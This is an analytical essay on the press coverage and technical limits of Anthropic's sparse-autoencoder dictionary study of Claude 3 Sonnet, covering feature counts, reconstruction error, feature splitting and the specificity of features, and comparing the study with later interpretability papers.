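VentureBeat went furthest in describing the model as a thinker. It writes that models' "brains" work on a fundamentally different level from ours, that people can't follow their "line of thought", that steering is "a little like AI mind control", and that Claude was "duped" into writing a scam email. Templeton and colleagues got that email by setting the scam-email feature to ten times its usual maximum, which changed numbers in the middle of the model but did not deceive it. However, the researchers also write that steering "tricked" the model into believing it had to do an addition, though they put "tricked" in quotation marks.

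TIME and Axios inconsistently used quotation marks to show readers that a word was not meant literally. TIME puts "brain" in quotation marks in its third paragraph but not in its tenth, where it writes that researchers have been trying for years to "peer into the brains of neural networks." Axios uses the marks in its text but not in its headline. They are easy to lose when someone shortens a sentence or writes a title.

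TIME and GZERO Media both reported that Anthropic had announced or claimed a "breakthrough". The company's post used the terms "a significant advance" and "an important milestone", which are also strong but imply less of a break from earlier work. Some of Perrigo's wording may reflect what Olah told him, since he later writes that Olah considers the research a breakthrough.

WIRED introduced the comparison to the Rosetta Stone, and Gizmodo repeated it. The comparison flatters the study, because the real stone carried a Greek text that scholars could already read beside the Egyptian scripts they couldn't, so they could check a translation against it. Anthropic's researchers had no parallel text. They worked out what a feature meant from the passages that activated it and from what the model did when they changed the feature's value.

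Axios uses a mechanical image, "dials" that researchers can adjust directly. In some ways this is the best of the press's images, because it describes steering without attributing a mind to the model. But Axios then warns that the wrong people could use "the same dials that make the models safer" to increase their capacity for harm. The present-tense "make" reads as though the dials had already made a model safer. Axios also omits Anthropic's answer to this worry, that anyone with access to a model's weights already has much simpler ways to remove its safeguards.

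### Factual slips

The reports contain many clear errors, but most are small and not all of them favor Anthropic. VentureBeat contrasts the millions of features in the study with "the relative billions" in today's largest models, which makes the result look smaller. The "billions" figure appears to have no basis, since the researchers didn't estimate the total. GZERO Media reports that Anthropic disclosed "10 million" features in a blog post, but the post gives only "millions".

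The reports also disagree on how many neurons Claude Sonnet has. TIME gives it "billions of neurons", while the passage from Ars Technica on beSpacific says millions. Anthropic did not disclose the model's size, so neither outlet could have taken its number from the paper. TIME may have confused neurons with parameters, the far more numerous adjustable weights that connect them.

Gizmodo also misstated the paper's purpose, describing it as an attempt to explain why Claude "chooses to generate content about certain subjects over others". Axios confused features with the things they represent when it wrote that the features "were places, things, concepts". Anthropic had used similar shorthand that week, so Axios's error came partly from the company.

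TIME also made a more serious error about how the researchers changed the model's behavior. After listing features for bias, fraud, toxic speech and manipulation, Perrigo writes that they could do this by "suppressing each of these collections of neurons". In the main text of the paper, Templeton and colleagues turn up features for these subjects, forcing the model to write a hateful rant, a scam email or a plan to keep a secret. Those experiments show that a feature can produce bad behavior, but TIME's readers would have thought the team had shown how to remove it. Perrigo's example of unsafe code has the same problem.

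Outlets also kept confusing the paper with the post. On the day of publication, VentureBeat credited lines from the post to the paper. In *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a June article on how little AI companies understand their own models, Axios invited readers to "read a paper" by Anthropic called "Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model". That is the title of the post, so readers who looked it up would have found nothing there about how accurately the dictionary copied the model.

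## How much of the model did the map cover?

Anthropic's word "map" comes from charts that show how features relate to one another. Templeton and colleagues compared pairs of features by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. For directions of length 1, the similarity is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, so (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. The Alcatraz feature is near the Golden Gate Bridge feature on the chart because their directions are similar, and its position doesn't correspond to a place inside Claude 3 Sonnet.

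Templeton and colleagues describe three of these neighbourhoods in detail. Around a feature for immunology, they found separate clusters about people with weakened immune systems, particular diseases, vaccines, and legal and social immunity. The neighbourhood of "inner conflict" had no clean clusters, but features for balancing trade-offs were next to those for opposing principles and legal conflict, and further from those for guilt and emotional struggle. This is decent evidence that nearby features have related meanings, and in that sense the charts are maps.

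The charts of features are poor guides to coverage, though. They show only the features in the dictionary, with no blanks for what is missing like those for unexplored land on an old world map. The two larger dictionaries have a group of features about earthquakes, but the researchers found nothing like it in the corresponding neighbourhood of the smallest one. Someone with only the smallest dictionary's chart couldn't notice the gap.

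### Features that split

The larger dictionaries also have more features for things the smaller ones already covered. The 1-million dictionary has a feature for San Francisco. Templeton and colleagues found two features in its place in the 4-million dictionary and eleven in the 34-million dictionary, each for something more specific. Researchers call this feature splitting.

Because features split, their number is a bad measure of how much of the model the researchers had covered. Ten of those eleven features raise the count but only add detail about a city the map already included. The earthquake features, by contrast, cover a subject that was missing from it. A larger dictionary usually has more of both kinds, and the total doesn't distinguish between them.

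### One layer, and features smeared across several

All three dictionaries came from the middle layer alone. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many layers Sonnet has, so nobody outside the company can work out what share of the layers the study covered.

The missing layers matter because the model does different work at different depths. Templeton and colleagues looked for features that represented the intermediate steps of an inference, but for some prompts they found only features related to the input or output words. They suspected that the interesting computation had happened before or after the layer they were studying, and their preliminary results from dictionaries at other layers did reveal intermediate steps.

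Training a separate dictionary at every layer would not fully solve the problem, because of what the researchers call cross-layer superposition. Language models are trained to make good predictions, and it mostly doesn't matter for that purpose which layer produces a given feature, so several layers may each supply part of it. In a hypothetical 40-layer model, for example, layer 10 might supply 50% of a feature, layer 15 another 30% and layer 30 the remaining 20%. A dictionary trained only on the output of layer 10 would get half of the feature and might miss it.

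The residual stream helps with this because it sums the layers' contributions. At layer 20 of the invented model, it already contains those of layers 10 and 15, so a dictionary can find 80% of the feature in one place. Layer 30's contribution is missing because that layer hasn't run yet. Templeton and colleagues write that features partly represented by later layers will remain "impossible to properly interpret", and they consider the issue very fundamental. They studied the middle of the model, where the residual stream includes contributions only from the first half of the layers.

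### Twelve million live features

Many features in the dictionaries never activated in a test on ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues called these features dead, and larger dictionaries had a much higher share of them.

| Dictionary | Entries | Dead | Live (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4 million | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

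The largest dictionary has 32 times as many entries as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live features. The team expected better training to reduce the number of dead features.

The definition may be slightly too strict. A working feature for something that appears once in 20 million tokens would have about a 60% chance of never activating in the sample, in which case it would count as dead. Some of the 22 million dead entries could therefore be features for very rare things. The paper doesn't estimate how many, and it uses the figure of 12 million when it compares the dictionaries.

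### The London boroughs

To find out what was missing, the researchers needed a set of concepts that Sonnet had definitely learned, such as the boroughs of London. Sonnet could list all of the boroughs when asked, and for many areas it could name tens of streets.

Templeton and colleagues gave the model a short prompt naming a concept and noted the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each feature from the text that activated it, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. The standard was fairly strict. For Richard Feynman, the explanation "mentions of mid-20th century physicists, such as Richard Feynman" would fail, while "mentions of mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just pass.

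Even in the largest dictionary, the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The true coverage may be higher, because the procedure could have missed a borough's feature if it was only the sixth most active or if Sonnet explained it badly. Still, a gap of 40% is large for places the model can easily name, and the researchers concluded that the model contains many more features than they had found.

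London boroughs are also easy to check because anyone can look up the full list. Nobody has a list of everything Sonnet represents, so the team's belief that it was "orders of magnitude short" is a judgment based on gaps like this one. That belief applies even to the middle layer alone.

### How rare a concept can be

Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training text. Frequently mentioned chemical elements almost always had one, and obscure elements did not. Templeton and colleagues measured this for elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose concepts with unambiguous one-word names so that they could count mentions by searching the text, although "lead" still caused false matches.

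The study found that a concept has about an even chance of getting its own feature when its frequency is around $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of live features in the dictionary, though the measured threshold was consistently a little lower. For the largest dictionary, $1/N$ is about once in 12 million tokens. The rule fitted all three dictionaries, and the threshold was similar in all four categories.

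The researchers speculate that the rule comes from Zipf's law. In many collections, such as words ranked by frequency or cities ranked by population, the $n$th item is about $1/n$ as frequent or as large as the first. If concepts follow the same pattern, the millionth most common concept is a tenth as common as the hundred-thousandth, and a dictionary that picks up concepts roughly in order of frequency needs ten times as many features to include it.

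The rule gives an idea of how far the dictionary was from covering rarer knowledge. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, $N$ has to be about a billion. The largest dictionary had 12 million live features, so this is

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{12{,}000{,}000} \approx 83$$

times as many. If 65% of the entries died again, the dictionary would need almost 3 billion entries to keep a billion alive.

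The computation required grows even faster, because it is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the amount of training data. Templeton and colleagues reason that the data would have to grow in step with the number of features, because each rare concept must appear often enough for the dictionary to learn it. With 83 times the features and 83 times the data, training a dictionary for just one layer would take about 6,900 times as much computation. This rough calculation assumes no improvement in the method, but it shows why the researchers said the field needed much more efficient algorithms.

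A concept without its own feature may still be present in the dictionary's copy of the model's activity as a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues give the example that two broader features, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", would be enough to specify New York City. Combinations of features for London, local government and parts of the city might represent the missing London boroughs in the same way. The 60% figure measures the share of boroughs with their own feature, so the dictionary may have captured information about more of them. But a place that appears only as a combination of features is hard for a reader of the map to find.

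### Which count is right?

Readers have seen at least five different figures for the number of features in Sonnet. Anthropic's post used "millions", which is vague but correct. GZERO Media gave 10 million. Josh Batson, a co-author of the paper, told WIRED it was 17 million. The paper reports 34 million entries in its largest dictionary, about 12 million of them live.

GZERO Media's unsourced number is the closest to the live count, probably by accident. Batson's figure of 17 million is harder to explain. It is about half the number of entries in the largest dictionary. It is also close to the total number of live features in all three dictionaries, which is between 15 and 16 million, but that total would count San Francisco three times. He may have been using a different definition or a later count.

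The highest figure came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that the company had found "over 30 million features" in Claude 3 Sonnet, and called "finding and identifying 30 million features" a significant step forward. That figure is right only if it counts every entry in the dictionary. About 22 million entries were dead by the paper's own test, meaning that no text in the sample activated them, so nobody could have identified what they stood for. Twelve million would have been a better number for "finding", but it is still too high for "identifying", because the researchers checked only a small part of the live features.

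Amodei was more careful about the total number of concepts. He wrote that even a small model may contain a billion or more, and that Anthropic had found "only a small fraction" of them. On his estimate, 30 million features would be at most 3% of the total and 12 million at most 1.2%. He states the billion as a belief and gives no calculation for it in the essay, but it fits well with the paper's phrase "orders of magnitude short".

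### Do researchers have to be looking for a feature?

David Bau, the researcher outside Anthropic whom Levy consulted for WIRED, gave a different reason for the gaps. Levy reported him as saying that dictionary learning can't find anywhere near all of a model's concepts, because you have to be looking for a feature to identify it.

This account of the training is wrong because a dictionary, unlike a linear probe, learns without target concepts. The London boroughs are also a counterexample, because the researchers knew which features they were looking for and still failed to find 40% of them.

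Bau's remark is a much better description of what happens after training. Templeton and colleagues had too many features to inspect one by one, so they mainly found interesting ones by writing a prompt about a subject and seeing which features became active. For the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", for instance, the top five included the famous Golden Gate Bridge feature, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. When the list was full of features for punctuation or other irrelevant details, the team compared several prompts. To find features for a picture of the bridge, they removed all those that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift.

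A feature can go unnoticed among 12 million others if nobody thinks to write a prompt for it. The team could also find features without a target concept, by browsing the neighbours of a known feature or having an AI model label features automatically. But the features that appeared in the paper and the press, especially those about deception and bioweapons, are there largely because somebody looked for them. Levy's sentence may have shortened a longer explanation in which Bau made this distinction.

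Anthropic's choice of training text also affected what the dictionary could learn. A concept that never appears in that text cannot get a feature, even if the model represents it.

### Is there a complete set to find?

The phrase "a small fraction of the features" implies that the model has a definite number of them, but Templeton and colleagues weren't sure it does. They admitted that they wouldn't know if they had found all the features, and added "if that's even the right frame!" Later research has given more reason for this doubt but hasn't settled the question.

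Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a dictionary could provide "canonical units", their term for a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. Some helped the smaller dictionary reproduce the model's activations more accurately, which showed that they carried information it had lacked. Others made it less accurate because they repeated information it already had. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary for the small language model GPT-2, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size. The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete, as Anthropic's were.

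The second experiment is a bigger problem for the idea that the map improves as it grows. Leask and colleagues trained another dictionary on the directions of an existing one, to see whether its features were made of simpler parts. The new dictionary split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few other things, including words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, an AI model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

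The cause is the penalty on feature activity. Imagine a model that represents three colors and three shapes. Six features cover everything, but each colored shape activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one is active at a time. The penalty favors the nine features even though they contain nothing new. Some of the 12 million live features in Sonnet's dictionary may be combinations of this kind, including its own feature for Einstein. But Leask and colleagues studied only two fairly small models, and note that they had no dictionaries as large as Anthropic's.

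Training a dictionary again on the same data can also produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features of two trained dictionaries as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if the encoder directions and the decoder directions each had a similarity of at least 0.7. With 131,000 features on the model Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. With 32,000 features on a much smaller model, 42% were shared, and after nine runs about 35% of a dictionary's features had still appeared in no other. Many of the unshared features made sense to a reader, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

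It is hard to tell how far this applies to Sonnet. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries of the type Anthropic used, with ReLU and a penalty on total activity, agreed better across runs than the newer type they used for their main figures. But they also found that agreement fell as dictionaries grew, and Anthropic's largest had 256 times as many entries as the one for Llama. Templeton and colleagues report only one dictionary of each size, so their study does not measure agreement across runs.

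Two dictionaries can also perform about equally well and still contain different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. A dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reproduced the model's activity nearly as well as the large one, but in one of the models they studied, only 2% of its features closely matched features in the large one. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. Ghosh and colleagues also describe work by Gerasimov and colleagues that makes the disagreement look less drastic. The features that change from run to run contribute little to the reconstruction, and they fall within the same small regions of the activation space each time. On this account, the dictionaries cover the same regions but divide them up differently.

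Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) present the most optimistic recent evidence in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model has a fixed set of basic features and prove that, under certain conditions, larger dictionaries should recover more of them, starting with the most common. The proof can't show that such features exist, so they tested its predictions. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. Broad features that disappeared through splitting sometimes came back when the dictionary grew further, and one such loss didn't occur when the smaller dictionaries could use as many features at once as the largest ones. If this holds generally, splitting is partly a result of setting the penalty too high, and larger dictionaries would make the map more complete.

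These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, roughly 2% of the largest dictionary in the test, so the common features can be stable while much of the rest varies from run to run. Peng and colleagues also worked with embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for search and comparison, and their findings may not apply to the middle layers of a chatbot. If they do, a second dictionary for Sonnet would probably contain a Golden Gate Bridge feature again, but many of its rarer features could be different.

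## How accurately did the dictionary reproduce the model's activity?

A dictionary can have the right features and still reproduce the model's activity inaccurately. Templeton and colleagues give one figure for the accuracy of Sonnet's three dictionaries: each explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Neither Anthropic's post nor any of the six news reports mentioned this figure.

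### What 65% of the variance means

To judge whether the reconstruction error is large, researchers compare the dictionary's copy $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ of an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with a very crude copy, the average activation $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$, used every time regardless of the text. The variance explained is the share of the crude copy's squared error that the dictionary removes:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert \mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}$$

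A perfect dictionary scores 100%, and one that does no better than the average activation scores zero.

The 65% figure sounds more accurate than it is because the formula squares the distances. If 35% of the variance is left over, the copy's typical error is $\sqrt{0.35} \approx 0.59$ times the typical distance between an activation and the average activation.

In the invented example with three numbers, the activation was (2.0, 1.0, 0.1), which has a squared length of 5.01, and the copy had a squared error of 0.09. If the average activation in that model is zero, the error is less than 2% of the total. A copy of (0.8, 0.5, 0.1) would have an error of about 34%, which is close to the figure for Sonnet.

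All three dictionaries reached at least 65%, but Templeton and colleagues don't give separate figures. The largest probably did better, since larger dictionaries reached a lower training loss. The figure is also an average over many tokens, so the copies must have been more accurate for some pieces of text than for others.

### Replacing the activations with the copy

Variance explained doesn't measure how much the missing part affects the model's output. In the example, the dictionary left out "Korean text", which had a strength of only 0.1 and accounted for 0.2% of the squared length. If a later layer used that number to set the output language, leaving it out could change the whole answer. A large error, on the other hand, might have little effect if it lies in directions that later layers don't use.

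Researchers can test a dictionary's accuracy by substitution. They run the model on a text through the layer they are studying, replace each activation with the dictionary's copy, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. Then they measure how much worse the model predicts the next token, usually by the increase in cross-entropy loss. For a single token, this loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the copy lowers that probability from 50% to 25%, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.39.

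Anthropic's team had used a substitution test on its one-layer model in 2023. Templeton and colleagues report the variance explained by the Sonnet dictionaries, but no substitution test results. Their steering experiments can't replace this test, because the steered model still had the part of the activations that the dictionary had missed.

### OpenAI's result for GPT-4

Sixteen days after Anthropic's paper, OpenAI published a test on GPT-4. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on 40 billion tokens, using activations from five sixths of the way through the model. When the dictionary's copy replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% as much computing power.

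Language models improve slowly as computing power grows, so the substitution did not make GPT-4 a tenth as good. A model trained with a tenth of the power can still write fluent text. But the substitution cancelled out the benefit of the last tenfold increase in computing power, and AI companies spend heavily on such increases.

The same dictionary scored 98.2% on a more common measure. To calculate that score, researchers also run the model with the activations set to zero, which ruins its predictions, and work out how much of the damage the dictionary avoids. Suppose, for illustration, that the loss is 2.0 normally, 12.0 with zeros and 2.18 with the copy. The dictionary then avoids 9.82 of the 10 points of damage, or 98.2%. Gao and colleagues distrust this measure because zeroing the residual stream does so much harm that even a poor copy scores well. They consider the comparison with computing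 power more natural. A journalist who saw only the 98.2% would have thought the copy was almost perfect.

The GPT-4 result can't be used to estimate how well Sonnet's dictionary would have done. There is some reason to expect a worse result for Sonnet, because Gao and colleagues used a newer type of dictionary that reproduced activity more accurately than Anthropic's type in their comparisons, and only 7% of its features were dead. However, the two studies used different models and layers, and Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy.

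### Why the penalty sets features too low

Part of the error is shrinkage, the side effect of the penalty on feature activity. Its size is easy to work out for a feature whose direction has length 1 and is at right angles to those of the other active features. Call its true strength $a$ and the dictionary's score $f$. The feature then adds this much to the training loss:

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

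The sum is smallest when $f = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, every such feature comes out 0.2 too low, as "bridges" and "San Francisco" did in the example. Weak features lose a larger share of their strength, and a feature whose true strength is below 0.2 disappears, as "Korean text" did.

Templeton and colleagues believe that shrinkage "significantly harms" their dictionaries' performance, no matter how many features they find or how much computing power they use. They tried a different penalty, based on the tanh function, which levels off at high values. This improved their measured results but made the features harder to interpret, and they don't know why.

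Gao and colleagues removed the penalty. Their design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring features for each token and sets the rest to zero. To check for shrinkage, they held the set of active features fixed and looked for the scores that would give the most accurate copy. These scores were on average higher than the ones that dictionaries of Anthropic's type had produced, but TopK dictionaries showed no such bias. Correcting the scores in the older type closed only part of the accuracy gap between the two designs, so shrinkage was not the older type's only weakness.

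### No answer key

The failed tanh penalty illustrates a broader problem that Templeton and colleagues call "Inability to Evaluate". The training loss is only a proxy for interpretability, and there is no list of Sonnet's true features to check a dictionary against. The team found the proxy useful because dictionaries with a lower loss tended to have more interpretable features. But they also had to choose how much accuracy to give up for sparsity, and they write that they have "little confidence" that their choice was the best.

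Accuracy alone is a bad guide to a dictionary's quality. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible activation. It would reproduce each one perfectly with a single active feature but explain nothing, because it would only list the activations.

Researchers have tried several other ways to score dictionaries. In board games, they know which facts about the position a model should represent, so they can check whether a dictionary has found them. For ordinary text, Gao and colleagues collected 61 sets of examples for properties they expected a model to represent, such as sentiment or the language of a passage, and tested whether any single feature picked out each property. They acknowledge that the test depends on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

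Another of their tests comes closer to measuring how much of a model people can understand. They wrote simple explanations of features as short token patterns, used those patterns to predict the features' scores, and rebuilt the activations from the predictions. They then measured how well the model performed with the rebuilt activations. On the small model GPT-2, this did better than an explanation based only on pairs of neighbouring tokens. That is a low standard, but the test penalises both inaccurate reconstructions and wrong explanations.

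### The "dark matter" of the activations

Gao and colleagues found that the error fell as dictionaries grew, but their data fitted a curve that levelled off above zero. With 128 features active per token, their formula for GPT-4 gives a minimum error of about 18% of the variance, even for an infinitely large dictionary. Another of their formulas, based on computing power, gives 9%, so the minimum is very uncertain. They suggested that activations might contain some other structure, or even noise, that a sum of a few features can't capture.

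In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict the errors of dictionaries for three open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using only weighted sums of the original activation's values. They could predict about half of the error on average, and between 15% and 72% for individual dictionaries, whereas random noise would be unpredictable. They predicted the size of the error even better, accounting for 70% to 95% of its variation from token to token. Larger and smaller dictionaries mostly had high error on the same passages.

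The researchers checked whether the predictable error came from shrinkage, meaning that each copy was a weaker version of the original activation. If it did, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, and the cosine similarity between them would be close to 1. It was about 0.5, so most of the predictable error had some other cause.

The predictable and unpredictable parts of the error changed differently as the dictionaries grew. The predictable part shrank, probably because it included features that the smaller dictionaries hadn't yet learned. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed roughly the same size as long as the number of active features didn't change. Engels and colleagues also trained new dictionaries on each part separately. The dictionary for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other,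 and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, but they suggest that the unpredictable part contains fewer undiscovered features.

In substitution tests, both parts of the dictionary's error made the model's predictions worse, roughly in proportion to their size. Earlier work by Wes Gurnee, which Engels and colleagues cite, had found that dictionary errors did more damage than random changes of the same size. Later studies found that this difference disappeared when the random changes followed the direction from one real activation to another. Dictionary errors may therefore be no worse than other realistic changes of that size, though they still harm the model's predictions.

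Attempts to reduce the error had limited success. Engels and colleagues used a slower but more powerful method to choose the active features. This cut the unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the unpredictable part of the error almost unchanged. With dictionaries from earlier parts of the model, they could predict up to about 10% of the total error. They concluded that researchers need to make dictionaries better, "not just bigger".

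These experiments used dictionaries released in 2024, so they can't show how much the designs of 2025 and 2026 have reduced the error. Higher variance explained for a newer dictionary wouldn't show this either, because that score also depends on the model, the layer and the number of active features. A fair comparison would keep those the same and include a substitution test.

### Did a news story need to mention it?

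Reporters had decent reasons to leave out reconstruction error. It takes space to explain, and readers could easily mistake the 65% figure for the share of Sonnet's concepts that the researchers had found. The study's most striking result also doesn't depend on accurate reconstruction, since a feature can respond to the Golden Gate Bridge and change what the model writes even if the dictionary misses much of the model's other activity.

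General readers can understand this point, though. OpenAI listed it among the limitations in its public announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), and explained that running GPT-4 through the dictionary was like using a model trained with "roughly 10x less compute". The Decoder then told its readers that the dictionary doesn't show everything the original model can do.

Reconstruction error matters most for the claim that researchers can now read a model. A list of active features describes the dictionary's copy of an activation, but the model computes its answer from the original. The model may still represent a concept missing from the list in the part of the activation that the dictionary failed to reproduce.

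Templeton and colleagues thought that shrinkage would remain however many features they found, and Engels and colleagues later found that part of the error barely changed as dictionaries grew. The better-known caveat, that Anthropic had found only a small fraction of the features, doesn't cover these errors because it implies that a larger dictionary would fix them. A short article about the bridge feature could reasonably leave all this out, but one that promised insight into the model's reasoning, as Gizmodo's did, should have told readers that the researchers were working from an imperfect copy of the model's activity.

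## Does an active feature show what the model is thinking?

Even when the dictionary copies an activation well, someone still has to work out what each active feature stands for. WIRED reported that a group of neurons showed Claude was "thinking" about the Golden Gate Bridge, and Amodei has written of "figuring out what the models are thinking". There is no agreed test for whether a language model thinks, but researchers can test whether the text is about the bridge when the bridge feature is active, whether the feature is active whenever the bridge comes up, and whether the model uses the feature to produce its answer.

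### Brain scans and features

In WIRED, Levy compared the study with neuroscience research that uses MRI scans to tell what a person is thinking about. In a typical experiment, researchers show a volunteer pictures of objects, record the brain's response to each, and train a program to match responses to objects. They then give the program new scans and count how often it names the right object. The accuracy figure is meaningful because the researchers chose the pictures and know which object the volunteer saw during each scan.

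Anthropic's researchers worked in the opposite order, naming the features only after finding them. They knew what text the model was processing, just as the neuroscientists know what picture the volunteer saw. But they hadn't chosen the text to illustrate particular concepts, so they had no correct names to check theirs against. Levy's comparison to the Rosetta Stone fails for the same reason.

The word "thinking" is also ambiguous. If the bridge feature is active on a sentence about the bridge, that may only mean the model has recognized the words. Some features respond to more than the words themselves. Templeton and colleagues describe an addition feature that is active on the name of an invented function, "bar", when the code defines it to add two numbers, and inactive when the code defines it to multiply them. If "bar" just calls a second function, the feature is active only when that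 second function adds. The name "bar" doesn't indicate what the function does, so the model must have combined information from several lines of code. It would be reasonable to say the model worked out what "bar" does, whether or not it has a mind.

In TIME, Amodei based his comparison with an X-ray or MRI on the steering experiments, but an MRI scanner only records. Steering is closer to stimulating part of a brain with an electrode and watching what the patient does. The study used both recording and stimulation, which give evidence for different things.

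### A score from 0 to 3

Templeton and colleagues call a feature specific if the concept it is named after is reliably present when the feature is active. (In medicine, "specificity" means something else, the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears.) They measured it closely for four features: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, rated about 1,000 activations of each feature on this scale:

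- 0: the feature is completely irrelevant to the passage.
- 1: it is only vaguely related to the passage, or related to a part of it away from the highlighted text.
- 2: it is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the words near it.
- 3: it cleanly identifies the highlighted text.

The researchers also checked some of the ratings by hand. The strongest activations all fitted the labels very well, and the scores fell as the activations got weaker. The bridge feature responded almost entirely to references to the bridge when it was strongly active, but its weaker activations also included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The transit feature covered trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes, but its weak activations included mechanical instructions about which holes to use for particular parts.

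Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak activations. A feature's strength may represent the model's confidence that the concept is present, or the feature may activate slightly for related ideas. The dictionary may have separated the features badly, or other features may have interfered. The label may also be slightly wrong, in a way that shows up mostly at low values. A weak activation would mean "possibly the bridge" if strength represents confidence, but if the label is wrong, the feature never stood for just the bridge. Researchers can't tell from the ratings which explanation is correct.

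Those four features were unusually clear, so the researchers also tested 100 random features and, for comparison, 100 random neurons. For each one, Claude 3 Opus read passages that activated it, wrote an explanation, and used that explanation to predict its activity on new passages. The predictions were significantly better for the features, which also scored higher on the 0-to-3 scale. When people inspected 50 features and 50 neurons, they found that the neurons typically responded to several unrelated things.

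This is the paper's best evidence about ordinary features. A sample of 100 is large enough to compare averages, but neurons are a weak baseline, so a feature can be much clearer than a neuron and still have a misleading label.

### Good scores from an untrained network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) later raised a more basic problem with explanation scores in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained dictionaries on the Pythia models, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Those copies had learned nothing, so their features couldn't reflect anything learned from text.

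An AI model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per dictionary, then used it to judge whether the highlighted words in a passage were the right ones. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a control that represented each word with new random numbers every time it appeared. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in smaller models, which fits a 2023 finding by Bricken and colleagues that explanation scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

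A random network can produce readable features because the text going into it already has structure. The same word always enters as the same list of numbers, and random layers scramble that list consistently, so a dictionary can still find a feature for the word. Heap and colleagues found that the random networks' features were mostly tied to one or a few tokens and stayed simple in every layer, whereas the trained models' features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

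A random network could therefore have a feature for the word "bridge", but it is hard to see how it could have Sonnet's bridge feature, which responds to the bridge in many languages and in pictures. The addition feature is even harder to explain this way. Heap and colleagues' result mainly weakens the comparison of 100 features with 100 neurons, because some of those features may have scored well just by matching a word. Templeton and colleagues don't report running the same test on a random copy of Sonnet, so we can't tell how much of the average score came from learning. Researchers were still working on the problem in February 2026, when *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* asked in its subtitle whether these dictionaries beat random baselines.

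### How often the bridge feature is about the bridge

Robert Huben, who co-wrote one of the 2023 papers that established the method, argued in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) that the bridge feature is misnamed, because the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the feature is active. He compared naming it after its strongest examples to calling water "the drowning liquid", and estimated that the label fits less than 10% of the feature's activations.

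That figure is rough, and Huben calls it "an eyeballing of the graph". He had to judge how strong an activation must be for the label to fit and how many activations are that strong. Templeton and colleagues show both only in charts, so the 10% can't be confirmed from their text. Their description supports his general point, since it lists other monuments and bridges among the weaker activations. It gives less support to the word "irrelevant", because they write that weak activations often keep some connection with the label. Another bridge would normally deserve a 1 or a 2 on their scale, not a 0.

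Templeton and colleagues reply to this objection in the paper, saying that very weak activations probably don't mean much and that the largest ones have the most effect on what the model does. They also found that rounding weak activations to zero could improve specificity without adding much to the reconstruction error.

An invented example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose the feature is active 1,000 times. In 100 cases the text is about the bridge and the activation is at 60% of its maximum. In the other 900, the text is about something else and the activation is at 5%. By simple counting, the label fits 10% of the time. If each case counts in proportion to its strength, which one of Huben's co-authors proposed in the comments, the label's share is

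$$\frac{100 \times 0.6}{100 \times 0.6 + 900 \times 0.05} = \frac{60}{105} \approx 57\%$$

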